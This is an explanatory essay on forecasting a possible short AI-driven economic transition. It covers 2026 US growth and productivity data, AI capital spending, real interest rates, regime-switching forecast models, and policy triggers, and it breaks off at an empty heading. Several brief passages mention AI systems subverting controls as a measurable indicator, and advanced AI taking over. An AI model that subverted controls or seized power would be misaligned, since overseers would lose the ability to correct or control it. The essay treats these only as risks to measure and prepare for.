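A second year of data could settle whether a changeover is under way. On the tripling path, growth in that year is 9%. If growth that high has a 50% chance during a changeover and a 1% chance otherwise, the forecaster's estimate that one is under way rises from 51% to 98%. That leaves a little over three years before output has doubled within a year. A second year of 5% growth would change the estimate much less, because ordinary booms often last more than one year.

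### What US growth looked like in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. BEA also measures the economy by adding up incomes, and that measure grew at a rate of 4.4%, so the strong growth figure was probably not the result of an error in one set of data. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together rose at a rate of 5.8%.

But quarters like this are not rare. Growth was also above 4% in the third quarter of 2025 and then almost stopped in the fourth. If such a quarter had a 60% chance during a transition and a 30% chance otherwise, it would raise a 5% estimate that a transition is under way to only about 10%. Growth averaged about 2.3% over the four quarters to September 2026, below the average of 3.1% since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). In late November, Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*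 (2026) reported an estimate of 2.9% for the final quarter of the year.

AI was driving investment. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports the first official estimate for the third quarter, in which business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%. Housing investment fell by 3.3%.

However, much of the AI equipment came from abroad, and GDP calculations subtract imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related imports roughly canceled out the contribution of AI-related investment in the third quarter. This is a reason to watch world output as well as US output. A chip made in Taiwan for a data center in Texas adds little to American GDP when it arrives, but it adds to world output.

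Output per hour worked, or labor productivity, better indicates whether AI is helping people produce more. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that it rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the highest since 2020 and up from a first estimate of 3.6%. Hours worked did not change. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that this could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in a fast-growing economy.

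Productivity rose 2.4% over the full year. Since late 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. BLS also reports a 5.0% rise over the year at nonfinancial corporations, which is hard to reconcile with the much smaller rise for business as a whole. In manufacturing, productivity fell by 0.1%. Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Automation would tend to lower that share, but so would anything else that raised profits faster than pay.

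These figures are consistent with an early transition, but they aren't much evidence for one. In the year before the transition begins in the two-sector example, total growth is only 0.7 percentage points above normal, which is too small a difference to detect reliably in American data.

### What companies' spending suggests

Investment gives earlier evidence than output, because companies have to build data centers before they can use them. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, or about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

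They then ask how much more productive AI capital must have become for this spending to break even. In their model, companies want capital in proportion to its productivity, and a quarter of it wears out each year. The $155 billion of 2022 would have just replaced what wore out that year, so the companies had about $620 billion of capital. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which has to enlarge this stock and replace what wears out. The required rise in productivity is

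(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7-fold.

The AI sector makes up only about 3% of the US economy in the model, so a boom of this size adds about 5% to output by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for second and third booms of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, and give each a 50% chance.

| Further booms | Chance in the model | Output added by AI by 2030 | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
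| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The 50% is an assumption meant to express maximum uncertainty, so the investment data support only the first boom. Wachter and Wachter call the last scenario a "singularity", but growth in it remains finite, and output does not double between 2024 and 2030, even including ordinary growth. A forecaster who accepted the whole model would expect rapid growth but not an extremely short transition.

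The calculation assumes that the companies are investing sensibly. The formula would still give 2.7 if they were wrong about AI, or if each were investing as though it would win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter discuss both possibilities. When they repeat the calculation for each company, the required rise ranges from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle. The result also depends on spending that hasn't happened yet. If the five companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, the required rise would be about 2.4-fold. Wachter and Wachter write that the boom is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data".

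Spending is also growing much more slowly than in the two-sector example. It rose by 69% in 2025 and should rise by 98% in 2026, then by 44% in 2027. A sector growing by less than 100% a year can't double total output within a year, however large it becomes, unless the rest of the economy speeds up too. The value of what AI produces might grow faster than spending on data centers, but the faster growth would have to show up in customers' output or AI companies' sales.

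### What interest rates imply

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, which pushes up interest rates. An expected catastrophe would have a similar effect, because people have little reason to save money they don't expect to live to spend. Long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation, should therefore rise if investors come to expect either outcome.

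Real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, have risen. Lange (2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*) reported that ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.95% above inflation in early December. Robertson (2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*) reported in August that real rates had reached their highest level in more than a decade across major economies. Chinn (2026, *Is It Real?*) found that most of the rise in ten-year US rates since February was a rise in real rates.

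A rise of one percentage point in interest rates could reflect a chance of about 13% that two years of annual doubling will make everyone four times as rich within ten years. Suppose that a dollar is worth a quarter as much to people who are four times as rich, and let p be the chance of this growth. A bond that pays out after ten years then loses a fraction 0.75p of its value. An extra point of interest each year lowers the bond's price by about 9.5%, so p ≈ 13%.

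So if the whole rise came from investors thinking a short transition more likely, they would have raised their estimate of its probability by about 13 percentage points. The true increase is probably much smaller, because the rise has other good explanations. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, says that most commentators attribute the bulk of a roughly one-point rise over the past year to AI spending, but he suspects that investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher. Three models in EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) also point to expected short-term rates as the main cause. Heavy borrowing by AI companies also raises interest rates, whether or not the data centers turn out to be useful.

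Low interest rates would not rule out a transition. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the prospect of repeated AI booms raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point when investors are fairly averse to risk, because uncertainty makes them want more safe assets, which pushes the rate down. Even without an AI boom, the model gives a safe rate of about 3.6%, above the actual 2.95%. Changes in rates are therefore more informative than their level, but neither could show whether a jump in output would take two years or ten.

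### Telling an investment boom from a changeover

An investment boom raises growth only while investment is rising as a share of GDP. If AI spending goes from 2.4% of GDP in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027, it can add about one point to growth that year, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 3.4%, it adds almost nothing further. To add another point every year, spending would have to reach 4.4% of GDP in 2028 and 5.4% in 2029. In a transition to an AI-driven economy, growth would keep rising after investment leveled off, because the data centers and robots would make the rest of the economy more productive.

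The clearest sign of a transition would be output per hour accelerating for several years, both in industries that use AI and in those that build it. A boom draws workers and materials away from other projects, and Baker reports that construction of business buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. Robots that can do construction work would relieve the resulting shortage. Another test is electricity production, which would have to grow by about 17% a year during the first doubling of the robot economy in Binder's model.

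| Reading | Late 2026 | If it is only an investment boom | If a changeover has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output per hour over a year | Up 2.4% | Stays near 2% | Accelerates for several years in many industries |
| US manufacturing output over a year | Up 0.8% | Grows mainly where AI companies are customers | Grows rapidly, especially in machinery and metals |
| Business building other than data centers | Falling | Stays weak while AI spending is high | Recovers as machines relieve labor shortages |
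| Total growth after AI spending levels off | Not yet known | Falls back | Keeps rising |

The manufacturing figure is the strongest evidence that robots had not begun to multiply in the United States by late 2026. It is weaker evidence about other countries, or about a transition that starts in office work and reaches factories later. The first clear sign of such a transition would be unusually fast productivity growth in services such as software, law and finance.

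Computer prices are harder to interpret. Baker reports that they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling in the past. Buyers would bid up scarce chips in a speculative boom, but also if their AI were about to become extremely profitable. A forecaster could distinguish the two by checking whether AI companies' customers kept spending more on AI each year and produced more as a result. If sales stalled while spending on data centers kept rising, a bust would be more likely.

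## How should a long-run forecast represent a window of a year or two?

Pension planners, climate modelers and long-term investors need forecasts of output decades ahead, and they can't wait for the data to show whether the transition has begun. Most use an average growth rate for the whole period. An average describes steady growth well, but not a period in which most of the growth happens in a year or two.

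### What an average growth rate hides

Suppose that output grows by 2% a year for 28 years and by 100% a year for two. After thirty years it has reached

1.02^28 × 2^2 ≈ 7.0

times its starting level. Steady growth of 6.7% a year would give the same result, but output doesn't grow by 6.7% in any of the thirty years.

The average also leaves out when the two fast years come. The table compares steady growth with three possible dates for those years. Output is set to 1 in the year before the period.

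| Path | Output in year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Total produced in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in years 1 and 2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 157 |
| Doubling in years 15 and 16 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 110 |
| Doubling in years 29 and 30 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 48 |
| Steady growth of 6.7% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 95 |

All four paths end at the same level, but the economy produces more than three times as much over the whole period if the fast years come first as it does if they come last. A finance ministry that planned on steady growth of 6.7% would expect output of 3.6 in year 20. If the fast years came at the end, output would be 1.5, and tax revenue might be less than half of what the ministry had planned to spend.

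Ordinary growth is uneven too. Lera and Sornette (2016), in *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita*, found that growth in US output per person has alternated between about 1% and about 3% a year, so it is almost never at its long-run average of 2%. The average still works for forecasts decades ahead, because the fast and slow phases are short and largely cancel out. A single era of annual doubling would have no similarly large slowdown to offset it.

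### How forecasters arrive at the average

The simplest method is to assume that future growth will match the past average. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, give the formula for its margin of error. If yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ, and the forecaster has T years of data and looks h years ahead, then the average growth rate has a 68% chance of being within

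σ · √(1/h + 1/T)

of the past average. With σ = 3 percentage points, a century of data and a thirty-year forecast, the margin is 0.62 points. A forecaster who started from 2% would therefore expect average growth between about 1.4% and 2.6%. The 6.7% in the example is 7.5 margins above 2%, and the method gives growth that high a chance of about 1 in 30 trillion. But this tiny probability depends on assuming that growth will keep varying as it did in the past, which is exactly what a new regime would change.

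Official forecasters often rely on judgment instead. The US Social Security Administration publishes a central projection for up to 75 years ahead, along with a more favorable and a less favorable alternative. Lunsford and West found that its growth projections closely match those of their best statistical models.

More advanced methods focus on slow movements in the data. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) reduced quarterly US figures from 1947 to 2014 to their average and 12 numbers that measure slow waves in growth. The slowest wave completes half a cycle over the whole period, the next a full cycle, and so on. Müller and Watson discarded the faster movements because booms and recessions are an unreliable guide to growth over decades.

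Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, applied this approach to 113 countries with 97% of the world's population. They filtered out movements shorter than about 15 years, which reduced 118 years of data for a country to 17 numbers. Such a filter would blur a two-year era of fast growth if the data contained one. A plain 15-year average, which has a similar effect, would turn two years of 100% growth and 13 years of 2% growth into 15 years of 11.6% growth.

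Müller and colleagues forecast that world output per person will grow 2.0% a year over the next century, with a two-in-three chance that the average falls between 1.1% and 3.0%. At those rates, the average person in a hundred years would be between three and nineteen times as rich as today. The data contained little information about how much the trend itself can change, so their estimate of that variability stayed close to their initial assumption. When they assumed more variability, the range widened and the median forecast fell. The probability that a forecast assigns to unusual growth therefore depends largely on the modeler's initial assumption.

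Other forecasters ask experts. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus combined a survey of economists with a statistical analysis of past trends. *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), a university summary of their study, gives a median forecast of about 2% annual growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The survey's design, presented in *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth*, calls for experts to give an average annual rate.

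Over 90 years, two years of doubling would raise that average only modestly. If output per person grew by 2% in the other 88 years, the average would be 3.5%, about 1.4 standard deviations above the median. On a bell curve, the chance of growth at least that high is about 9%. An expert who expected a century of steady 3.5% growth would give the same answer as one who expected a two-year fast era, so readers of the survey could not tell them apart. Monthly doubling for a single year, by contrast, would raise the 90-year average to about 12%, far outside the survey's range.

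Forecasters can instead ask how high output will be on particular dates. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, asked ten economists for output per person in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. This allows for uneven growth between the dates but doesn't show whether the growth takes two years or fifty.

Rennert and colleagues also capped the most extreme results of Müller's model before using them to estimate the cost of carbon emissions. Their cap for any horizon was the fastest sustained growth in the historical record or the top of the experts' range, whichever was higher. Over fifty years, the cap was 7.0% a year, the rate Equatorial Guinea achieved between 1958 and 2008. Growth at that rate multiplies output about 29-fold. Two years of annual doubling followed by 48 years at 2% would raise output only tenfold and so stay under the cap. A year of monthly doubling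 would raise output to more than a hundred times the level the cap allows.

The cap is reasonable for its purpose. Without it, a few simulated countries would grow by more than 5% a year until 2300, and a world that grew that fast would have an average income of over $10 billion. The cap affects less than 1% of the results at each extreme. But it excludes the fastest transitions, which matters to anyone using the capped figures to judge the chance of a very short one.

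### How accurate long-run forecasts have been

Long-run forecasters have made large errors even without a change of regime. In 2010, the professional forecasters surveyed by Consensus Economics expected world growth of 3.3% in 2020, but by 2018 they had lowered their long-term figure to 2.5% (IMF, 2019). They cut their forecasts for individual countries by an average of 1.4 percentage points between 2007 and 2018. World output then fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, a one-year event that no long-run average had included. Money and Banking's *Forecasting Trend Growth* reviews successive estimates of how much the economy could produce and concludes that "we are not very good at forecasting trend growth".

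Lunsford and West tested statistical forecasts 10, 25 and 50 years ahead, using about a century of data from 23 countries. A good 68% range should contain the outcome 68% of the time. For growth in output per person, several methods came close to that rate in the median country, but results varied widely between countries. Across all the variables they studied, including inflation and interest rates, fewer than half of the tests came within ten percentage points of 68%.

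The choice of data also affects the forecast. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* reports that a model gives some chance of high growth this century when fitted to data since 1820 or 1950, but none when fitted only to data from 2000 to 2019.

For productivity, additive growth (equal gains each year) gives better forecasts than steady percentage growth. In most of the 23 countries that Jones and colleagues studied, assuming steady percentage growth made ten-year forecast errors 30% to 60% larger. In the United States, the additive model's productivity forecasts were also more accurate than those of professional forecasters, especially between 2010 and 2020.

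But neither model predicted the faster US productivity growth that began in the 1930s, and both models' forecasts for the 1950s were too low. The additive model's estimate of the yearly gain then more than tripled, but this took until about 1950. If the estimate adjusted just as slowly to two years of fast growth, it would be too low during those two years and too high for years afterward.

The difference between the two models is also small compared with the effect of a new regime. If productivity starts out growing by 1% a year, it rises 35% over thirty years under steady percentage growth and 30% under equal yearly gains. A new regime could raise output fourfold, and a forecaster could miss that even with the better model of ordinary growth.

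The experts in Rennert and colleagues' survey did unusually well on a test of how accurately they judged their own uncertainty. Nine of them gave ranges for 11 quantities whose true values the researchers knew, and six passed. In earlier studies, about three-quarters of 530 experts failed such a test. The survey result is some reason to trust the surveyed experts' ranges for ordinary growth, but the test couldn't show whether they can judge the chance of an event with only two precedents.

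### Forecasting each regime separately

Instead of publishing one average, a forecaster can make a separate forecast for each regime and give its probability. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next thirty years | Probability | Output at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2% | 60% | 1.8 |
| Growth rises to 5% and stays there | 25% | 4.3 |
| Growth is 2%, except for two years at 100% | 15% | 7.0 |

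The probability-weighted mean is 3.2, equivalent to growth of 4.0% a year, and none of the three forecasts is close to it. A planner who received only the mean would prepare for moderately faster growth, although the forecaster thinks no change is the most likely outcome. The three-line table gives the planner more useful information.

Karger and colleagues used a version of this method when they asked for the probability of several AI progress scenarios and for growth under each. But respondents still gave a single growth rate for each period, so an economist who expected a short burst of growth had to average it with growth in the rest of the period.

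Scenario sets often leave out probabilities. They are useful for testing a plan. For example, a pension fund can check whether it could pay its members in every scenario, however unlikely. But the scenarios may be too similar. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* describes how the US government based its estimates of climate damage on five scenarios for the economy, population and emissions. Critics objected that the five did not cover the true uncertainty.

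Even a set of twenty scenarios ranging from 1% growth to 5% would have the same fault for a short transition. A better set would vary the date of the fast era, its length and what follows it. For example, one scenario could have two years of doubling in the 2030s followed by ordinary growth, and another could have two such years in the 2050s followed by a collapse.

### Letting growth switch between regimes

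In a regime-switching model, growth can change in any year. The economist James Hamilton introduced a well-known version in 1989 to describe expansions and recessions. As Lam (1997), in *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence*, explains, Hamilton's model has two states, each with its own average growth rate:

growth in period t = average growth in the current state + ordinary fluctuations.

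Nobody observes the state directly, so the model estimates it from the growth figures. In each period the economy has a fixed chance, called the hazard rate, of moving to the other state, however long it has been in the current one. For a long-run forecast, one state could be ordinary growth and the other a fast era.

If the hazard rate is constant, the expected time until a switch is 1 divided by that rate. A fast era with a 50% chance of ending each year lasts two years on average, but half of such eras would end after one year, and one in sixteen would last at least five.

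A constant hazard is often unrealistic. Lam let the hazard depend on how long the current state had lasted, and found that US expansions became less likely to end as they aged, while contractions became more likely to end. The chance of a changeover would probably rise as AI improved and companies built more robots, and the chance of a fast era ending should rise as the economy approached physical limits. Lam also let growth slow within an expansion, which would suit a fast era that began with a jump and then faded.

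### Thirty years with a 2% hazard

Suppose that a thirty-year forecast starts with growth of 2% a year, and that each year there is a 2% chance that growth switches to 30% and stays there until the end of the forecast. The chance that no switch happens is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so the chance of a switch is about 45%.

| When growth switches | Probability | Output after 30 years | Share of the mean |
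|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 10% | 990 to 2,600 | 73% |
| Years 6–10 | 9% | 300 to 780 | 20% |
| Years 11–20 | 15% | 26 to 230 | 7% |
| Years 21–30 | 12% | 2.3 to 20 | Under 1% |
| Never | 55% | 1.8 | Under 1% |

The median output after thirty years is 1.8 times today's, exactly what 2% growth would give, because a switch probably won't happen in that time. The mean is 228 times today's. Almost three-quarters of it comes from switches in the first five years, which have only a one-in-ten chance of happening.

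Neither figure is a reliable summary by itself. The median does not show the 45% chance of a very different world, and a slight rise in the hazard can change the median abruptly.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of a switch in 30 years | Median output | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14% | 1.8 | 61 |
| 1% | 26% | 1.8 | 119 |
| 2% | 45% | 1.8 | 228 |
| 3% | 60% | 12.6 | 330 |
| 5% | 79% | 112 | 515 |

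Raising the hazard from 2% to 3% makes a switch more likely than not and increases the median sevenfold. Two forecasters with nearly identical views could therefore publish very different medians.

The mean is just as sensitive to timing. If the same 45% chance were confined to the first ten years, with a constant hazard, mean output would be about 560. If it were confined to the last ten, the mean would be about 5. The median would be 1.8 in both cases.

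### Date, length and number of doublings

So far we have assumed that the fast regime lasts until the end of the forecast. The table below keeps the 2% hazard but changes what happens after the switch. In the last three rows, growth returns to 2% when the fast regime ends, and there is no second switch.

| After the switch | Median output | Mean output |
|---|---|---|
| 30% growth until year 30 | 1.8 | 228 |
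| 30% growth for two years | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 100% growth for two years | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 100% growth, with a 50% chance of ending each year | 1.8 | 12.9 |

Limiting the fast era to two years makes the mean about a hundred times smaller when growth is 30%. It also makes the era's start date less important. If the era always lasts exactly two years, output in year 30 is the same whether it begins in year 3 or year 23. If it lasts until the end of the forecast, each year of delay reduces final output by more than a fifth. Forecasters should therefore estimate the start date and the length separately.

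The fast era has the same expected length in the last two rows, but the mean is three times as high when the length is uncertain, because rare long eras produce so much output that they outweigh the many short ones. If the forecast had no end date and there were no physical limits, the mean would be infinite, because each further year of doubling would be half as likely as the one before but would produce twice as much.

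The uncertainty about output therefore depends more on the number of doublings than on the number of years. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of total doublings is 10% too high or too low. Thirty years of 2% growth contain 0.86 doublings, so final output would be off by about 6%. Two years of monthly doubling contain 24 doublings, so final output would be more than five times higher or lower than expected. A forecast for a period of such rapid growth should give a range of doublings first and then convert it into output.

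The range for average growth often narrows as a forecast covers a longer period, even though the range for total growth widens. Müller and colleagues give a two-in-three chance that US growth per person will average between 0.6% and 2.7% a year over fifty years, and between 0.7% and 2.6% over a hundred. After fifty years, output per person would be less than three times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom. After a hundred, it would be six and a half times as high.

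### Where could the hazard rate come from?

Economists can estimate hazard rates for smaller changes in growth because they have many examples. Grinis (2017), in *Trend Growth Durations & Shifts*, identified lasting changes in the growth rates of 153 countries. The chance that a growth rate would last at least ten years was 72% in developed countries and 31% in developing ones. If the hazard was constant after the five-year minimum duration that Grinis imposed, these figures imply a yearly chance of change of about 6% in developed countries and 21% in developing ones.

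The typical change in a developed country was only 2.3 percentage points, so these hazards can't be used to estimate the chance of a jump to 30% or 100% growth. The method also couldn't identify a two-year fast era as a separate episode because of the five-year minimum. It would combine two years of 100% growth with at least three ordinary years, giving an average of at most about 41%.

For the world as a whole, forecasters have only two past cases, the shifts to farming and to industry. The hazard rate these cases imply depends on how one measures the time in which they happened.

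| Time in which two changes happened | Implied yearly hazard today | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million years | 0.0001% | 0.003% |
| 12,000 years | 0.017% | 0.5% |
| About 25 doublings of output | 0.35% | 10% |

The last row uses Hanson's count of seven to ten doublings in each of three eras and today's doubling time of 23 years. The first and last rows are based on the same two events, but the last gives a hazard thousands of times higher.

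Even if everyone agreed to count doublings, two events would be consistent with a wide range of rates. An ordinary 90% confidence interval for the hazard runs from about 0.06% to 1.1% a year, or a chance of 2% to 28% over thirty years. Calculating this interval also requires assuming that the hazard per doubling has stayed constant since the Stone Age, which nobody has a good reason to believe.

None of these figures is based on evidence about AI. A forecaster who thinks robots will soon be able to build more robots should choose a much higher hazard, and one who expects weak links to last for decades should choose a lower one. Either number is a judgment about technology and the economy, and the forecaster should present it as one, because a complicated switching model can make an invented 2% look like a measurement.

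The historical rates are still a useful starting point. A forecaster who moves from 0.35% to 2% a year has raised the hazard almost sixfold, and can ask whether the evidence about AI is strong enough to justify the increase.

### Forecasting beyond the fast era

A forecast that continues past the fast era also needs an assumption about what ends that era. Suppose output has just doubled twice, from 1 to 4. Twenty years later it would be 5.9 if growth returned to 2%, but about 0.6 if a disaster first destroyed 90% of output and growth then returned to 2%. If output instead began to double every month, it could be many orders of magnitude larger.

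Averaging these cases would produce a number that depends almost entirely on the last case and on where the forecaster thinks the physical limits are. Separate conditional forecasts are more informative. They also let different experts contribute, since someone who knows a lot about robot factories may know little about how a much richer world would govern itself.

Often the best choice is to stop the output forecast when the fast era ends and give only probabilities for what follows. A climate modeler who needs figures for 2100 can't stop there, but could run the model for each possible outcome and report how much the results differ.

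### Which figure suits which user

A finance ministry preparing next decade's budget mostly needs the forecast for ordinary growth, along with a separate test of how an early or late fast era would affect its revenue. If it used the mean of 228 from the 2% hazard example, it would have a better than even chance of being unable to pay the benefits it promised.

A legislature deciding whether to prepare emergency powers needs to know the probability of a switch before a particular date, and the eventual size of the economy hardly matters. At a hazard of 2% a year, the chance of a switch within a four-year term is about 8%.

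People deciding how much to save should take into account that extra money is worth less to them when they are rich. Suppose that each doubling of income is worth the same to them, a common assumption in economics. In the example, growth is 30% in 7.7 of the thirty years on average, and 2% in the other 22.3. If their income grew in line with output, the uncertain future would be worth as much to them as a certain increase of

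1.3^7.7 × 1.02^22.3 ≈ 12-fold.

This is far above the median but far below the mean. The mean suits only someone who values every additional unit of output equally, however much there already is. A very large charity might come close if it could always find equally good uses for more money and its funds grew with the economy.

An estimate of emissions or energy use should be based on the whole range of paths, because 30% annual growth for thirty years would require an energy system very different from today's. Scaling today's emissions in proportion to mean output would give a figure that matches no likely future.

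### A way to state the forecast

A forecast could cover all of this in five statements. The numbers below are invented and refer to world output from 2027 to 2056.

- **Ordinary growth:** if no changeover happens, output will grow by an average of 3% a year, with an 80% chance of an average between 2% and 4%.
- **Chance and date:** there is a 20% chance that output will double within some twelve-month period. This consists of 4% for the years to 2036, 8% for 2037–2046 and 8% for 2047–2056.
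- **Size and length:** if that happens, output will most likely double about three times before growth slows, with an 80% chance of between one and twelve doublings. The fast era will probably last between six months and five years.
- **Aftermath:** there is a 50% chance of a return to growth below 10% a year, a 20% chance of a plateau, a 20% chance that output falls by at least half, and a 10% chance of even faster growth.
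- **Basis:** the 20% is a judgment about AI and robots. The historical count of doublings alone would give about 10%.

If readers need a mean, the forecaster can add one and state the longest fast era it allows for. In this example, output would grow 4,096-fold at the upper end of the range for doublings, and the mean would depend mainly on outcomes near or beyond that.

Readers can check the statements separately and update them as time passes. If output has not doubled within any twelve months by the end of 2036, the 4% for that decade no longer applies. Without other news, the chance for the next twenty years is then 16% divided by 96%, or about 17%.

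## What can be prepared if the transition may last only a year or two?

A forecast with a 20% chance of output doubling within a year tells a government how seriously to take the possibility. What the government can still do once the signs appear depends on how fast it works. Hanson's three-year warning time is a reasonable one to plan with, and the example of an AI sector that triples every year gave about the same. A response is ready in time if

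time to decide + time to carry out ≤ warning time.

### How long institutions take

Governments have beaten a three-year deadline easily in some emergencies, but would have missed it by more than ten years with some ordinary reforms.

| Task | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency spending law | US CARES Act, from the declaration of a national emergency to signature (2020) | 2 weeks |
| Emergency energy supply | Germany's first liquefied gas terminal, from Russia's invasion of Ukraine to opening (2022) | 10 months |
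| Major new regulation | EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force (2021–2024) | 3 years 3 months |
| Training for a skilled trade | US electrician's apprenticeship | 4 to 5 years |
| Arms control treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention, from first negotiations to entry into force (1980–1997) | 17 years |
| New benefit system | Britain's Universal Credit, from the government's plan in 2010 to the last transfers of claimants | Over 14 years |
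| Nuclear reactor | Vogtle 3 in Georgia, from license application to commercial operation (2008–2023) | 15 years |

These are single cases, not averages, and the reactor and Universal Credit are notorious for their delays. But even the EU AI Act would have arrived slightly too late if the European Commission had proposed it on the day of the first clear sign.

The fastest responses relied on systems that already existed. The US tax authority could send pandemic payments within weeks because it had bank details for millions of households. Britain announced wage subsidies on March 20, 2020 and took the first claims a month later, using employers' payroll tax records. By contrast, Britain's Universal Credit, which merges six benefits into one, needed new software and new rules.

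Old computer systems also limit what a government can do quickly. In 2020, Congress considered replacing a share of each unemployed worker's lost pay, but many states' computers could not calculate it in time. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, which gave many low-paid workers more than they had earned before.

Retraining fits a short transition badly. An electrician who began an apprenticeship at the first clear sign would qualify only after output had doubled in a single year, and robots might be able to do the job by then. Income support is safer because it doesn't require anyone to guess which jobs will last. Expanding the power supply falls between the two. Nobody can plan and build a large reactor in three years, but a utility that already holds approved sites and grid connections could add gas or solar plants in that time.

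AI could shorten some of these times, for example by writing the software for a benefit system in days, but a parliament would still have to agree on who gets the money. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) doubt that even superintelligence would greatly speed up the negotiation of treaties or the creation of new institutions. Any measure that takes longer to set up than the warning time has to be ready beforehand, or legislators have to pass it early and let it start automatically when an indicator reaches a stated level.

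### Laws that start automatically

The United States already has such a law for recessions. Unemployed workers can claim up to 13 more weeks of benefits if the share of their state's insured workers on benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least a fifth higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. Congress set these conditions in advance, so it doesn't have to vote on the extra weeks during a recession.

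MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a "trigger point" for AI, such as when it has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. They fear that without one, each advance will look too modest to justify a response. This trigger should come earlier than one based on economic output, since AI research would probably speed up before the whole economy did.

Officials would need a way to measure the transition. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how much of a research budget goes to capital rather than staff, and how often AI systems subvert controls. None is reliable alone. Capital's share, for instance, could rise simply because chips became more expensive. The authors recommend reading several measures together, and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for figures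 companies won't publish.

Requiring two indicators reduces false alarms but also misses more real transitions. Suppose that an indicator has a 3% chance of giving a false alarm in any year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 60%.

If the law requires two such indicators in the same year, and their errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls below 3%. But if each indicator has a 60% chance of detecting a real changeover in a given year, the chance that both detect it that year is only 36%. A sensible law would therefore use one indicator to start cheap, reversible steps, such as hiring staff and testing payment systems, and require both before starting expensive ones.

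Legislators can also switch a trigger off. A 2010 US budget law requires automatic spending cuts when tax cuts and new spending add to the deficit, but Congress had canceled or postponed the cuts every time up to 2025. Legislators are more likely to keep triggers that pay people money than triggers that take it away. An automatic tax on AI companies might therefore fail just when the automatic payments it was meant to fund began.

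### Which problems can wait for AI's help?

One argument against preparing now is that advanced AI will either take over, in which case no other preparation matters, or follow instructions, in which case people can ask it to solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some tasks. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, searching for new drugs without it is useful only until then. They also see little value in preparing for nanotechnology, which they expect late in the transition, though they would like a few people to become experts in it.

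Other problems arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or company. The group would then also control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use that AI to restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities also close early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last important space agreement has stood nearly unchanged for almost sixty years. In another of their examples, two rival countries might agree that whichever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of winning everything, and the value it places on resources is the square root of their amount. If all the resources count as 1, the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1 = 0.2, while a guaranteed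 fifth is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, more than twice as much. The deal is possible only before anyone knows who will win, because a country that has already won no longer has this reason to share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want AI to be able to help sooner. Officials who work on sensitive subjects often can't use the best models, and changing the procurement and security rules takes time. In a two-year transition, a government that needed a year to approve an AI adviser wouldn't get it until the transition was half over.

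A more questionable proposal is to start the intelligence explosion earlier so that it takes longer. If companies find the easy software improvements now, automated researchers will have fewer to find quickly later. But an earlier start uses up time for preparation. If the explosion began two years sooner and lasted one year longer, it would end a year earlier, and every project that had to be finished by then would have a year less.

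### Assets and flexible law

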